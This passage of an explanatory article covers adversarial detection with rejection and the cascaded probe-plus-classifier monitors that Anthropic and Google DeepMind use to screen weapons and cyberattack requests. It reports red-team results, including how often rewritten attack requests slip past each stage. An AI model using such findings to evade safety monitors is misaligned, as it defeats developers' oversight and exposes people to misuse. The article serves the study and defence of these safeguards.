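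The argument resembles a result about error-correcting codes. If any two valid messages differ in at least five places, a receiver can detect up to four errors in a message, but can correct at most two by choosing the nearest valid message.

The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an input that the classifier labels differently. This detector also rejects some clean inputs near the boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the original classifier's robust accuracy.

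Both constructions need a search that is too slow in practice for a deep network, but Tramèr uses them to check whether published claims are plausible. If a detector appears robust at some distance, a slow classifier must exist that is equally accurate at half that distance, using no more training data. Tramèr compared 14 published detectors with the best classifiers then known. Each detector's accuracy here is a lower bound, found by subtracting its ordinary errors, false alarms and missed attacks from 100%.

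| Images and attack budget | Claimed for the detector | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, L2 of 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Small photographs, L2 of 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Small photographs, L2 of 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Small photographs, L-infinity of 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed, as in the first three rows. Tramèr thinks weak tests are a more likely explanation than an unnoticed breakthrough, because most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks that took no account of the detector. One test allowed changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, and no detector could do better than chance against changes that large.

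Results for defences with mathematical proofs fit the theorem closely. On the same small photographs, one classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% against changes of 4/255, and a detector had a proven accuracy of 37% against changes of 8/255.

The search is quick for a single decision tree or linear model, so a bank could build the detector. Suppose applicants to the loan tree can misreport only their debt ratio. If the bank refers everyone within 0.03 of the 0.40 threshold to a loan officer, an applicant with a ratio of 0.43 has to report a ratio below 0.37 to avoid review. The applicant must then understate the ratio by more than 0.06 instead of just over 0.03. This doubles the applicant's evasion distance, which a confidence threshold could not do for the tree. It also sends every honest applicant with a ratio between 0.37 and 0.43 to review.

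The theorem applies only if the measure of change obeys the ordinary rules of distance, and Tramèr notes that the usual measure for a sticker placed on an image does not. It also doesn't cover an attacker who can add content to a file but not remove it, because those changes can't be made in reverse. And it covers only detectors that see the same input as the classifier, so it doesn't apply to a loan officer who checks a credit register for information that isn't on the form.

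### Training a classifier to abstain

In later tests, the attacker knows about the rejection rule. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (2023) describes such an attack on Rejectron, a defence that uses a second model, the detector, to tell training data from possibly altered data. The attacker maximises a weighted sum of two terms. The first grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label, and the second grows as the detector becomes less likely to reject the input.

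Defenders can train against the same attacker. *ATRO* (2020) trains a classifier and a separate rejection function together on inputs changed to do the most damage to both. It treats attacks on the classifier alone as a weaker case. The separate function can reject inputs that a confidence threshold would accept, so the defender doesn't rely on the classifier having low confidence when it is wrong.

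In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) argue that rejecting an input should carry a penalty, because a defence trained without one may reject many slightly altered inputs that it could have classified correctly. Their penalty is largest when the change to the input is small, and may fall as the change grows. Their defence combines adversarial training with a test of whether the model's prediction is consistent. On a standard set of small photographs, it reduced the total loss under strong adaptive attacks by at least 7.3% compared with existing methods. The improvement held for attacks that it hadn't been trained against.

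That is a real but modest improvement for deep image networks. No test of these three methods included a switch to fixed rules or measured what happens after a person takes over.

### Cheap classifiers in front of stronger ones

AI companies screen requests to their language models with a related design called a cascade. A classifier that uses little compute checks every request and passes some to a classifier that uses more. The fallback is more complex than the first classifier, whereas a system that switches from a statistical model to rules falls back to something simpler.

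The low-compute classifier is often a probe, a small model that reads activations, the numbers a language model computes internally while processing text. Because the language model computes them anyway, the probe adds almost no work. A linear probe is a linear classifier with activations as its features, but nobody could follow its decision, because a probe that reads every layer of a medium-sized model has nearly 190,000 weights and the individual activations have no names.

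*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe monitors every exchange. If its score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned small language model, also scores the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45.

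Anthropic ran the cascade on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, without letting it affect users. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. A team of people could hardly review 55,000 exchanges in every million, but a second model can. The first version of the system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38% and computation by 23.7%.

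Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by having testers try to get past each one. They counted a serious failure when a single attack method got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Cost (previous generation = 100) | Share of real traffic refused | Serious failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
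| One classifier for whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a linear probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cascade with a probe uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier, mainly because so little of the traffic reaches the more compute-intensive model. The evidence that it is also harder to evade is weaker. Testers found one failure in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or two at the failure rate of the cascade without a probe, so the result doesn't show an improvement. The test rules also changed between designs.

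The probe seems to improve detection as well as speed. On about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, its scores agreed less with the second classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the second classifier caught more attacks than either did alone, as expected if they fail on different inputs. But the researchers chose the best weights for each combination on the same exchanges they used to test it, which somewhat inflates the result.

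Google DeepMind's cascade is closer to Chow's rule than Anthropic's is. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe's score settles the case when it is below a low threshold or above a high one, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, handles the cases in between. Anthropic's probe passes on everything above a single threshold, including the cases it scores as most likely to be harmful.

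They set the thresholds by giving different errors different weights. A false alarm on an ordinary request counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. A false alarm on a harmless question about security counts less than half as much as a missed attack. The table compares a simple linear probe, the more complex probe they selected, and Flash alone.

| Test requests | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
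|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Requests for attacks, missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests for attacks, rewritten to avoid detection, missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all nine tests | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The selected probe is nonlinear. It passes the activations through a small neural network and gives some parts of the text more weight than others. The linear probe had more than twice the weighted error of the selected one, so in this case the simpler probe was a worse first stage.

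The cascade sent about 8% of cases to Flash, a language model, and had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. But the margins of error are wide and overlap, and Kramár and colleagues chose the best operating point using the test results. The safer conclusion is that the cascade was about as accurate as Flash and far cheaper.

Neither result means the system is hard to evade for someone who adapts to it. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. A fallback can't solve this problem alone. The probe missed 42.5% of the rewritten requests, and any that it confidently judged harmless would never reach Flash. Even if the probe had sent every rewritten request to Flash, Flash would still have missed about a fifth.
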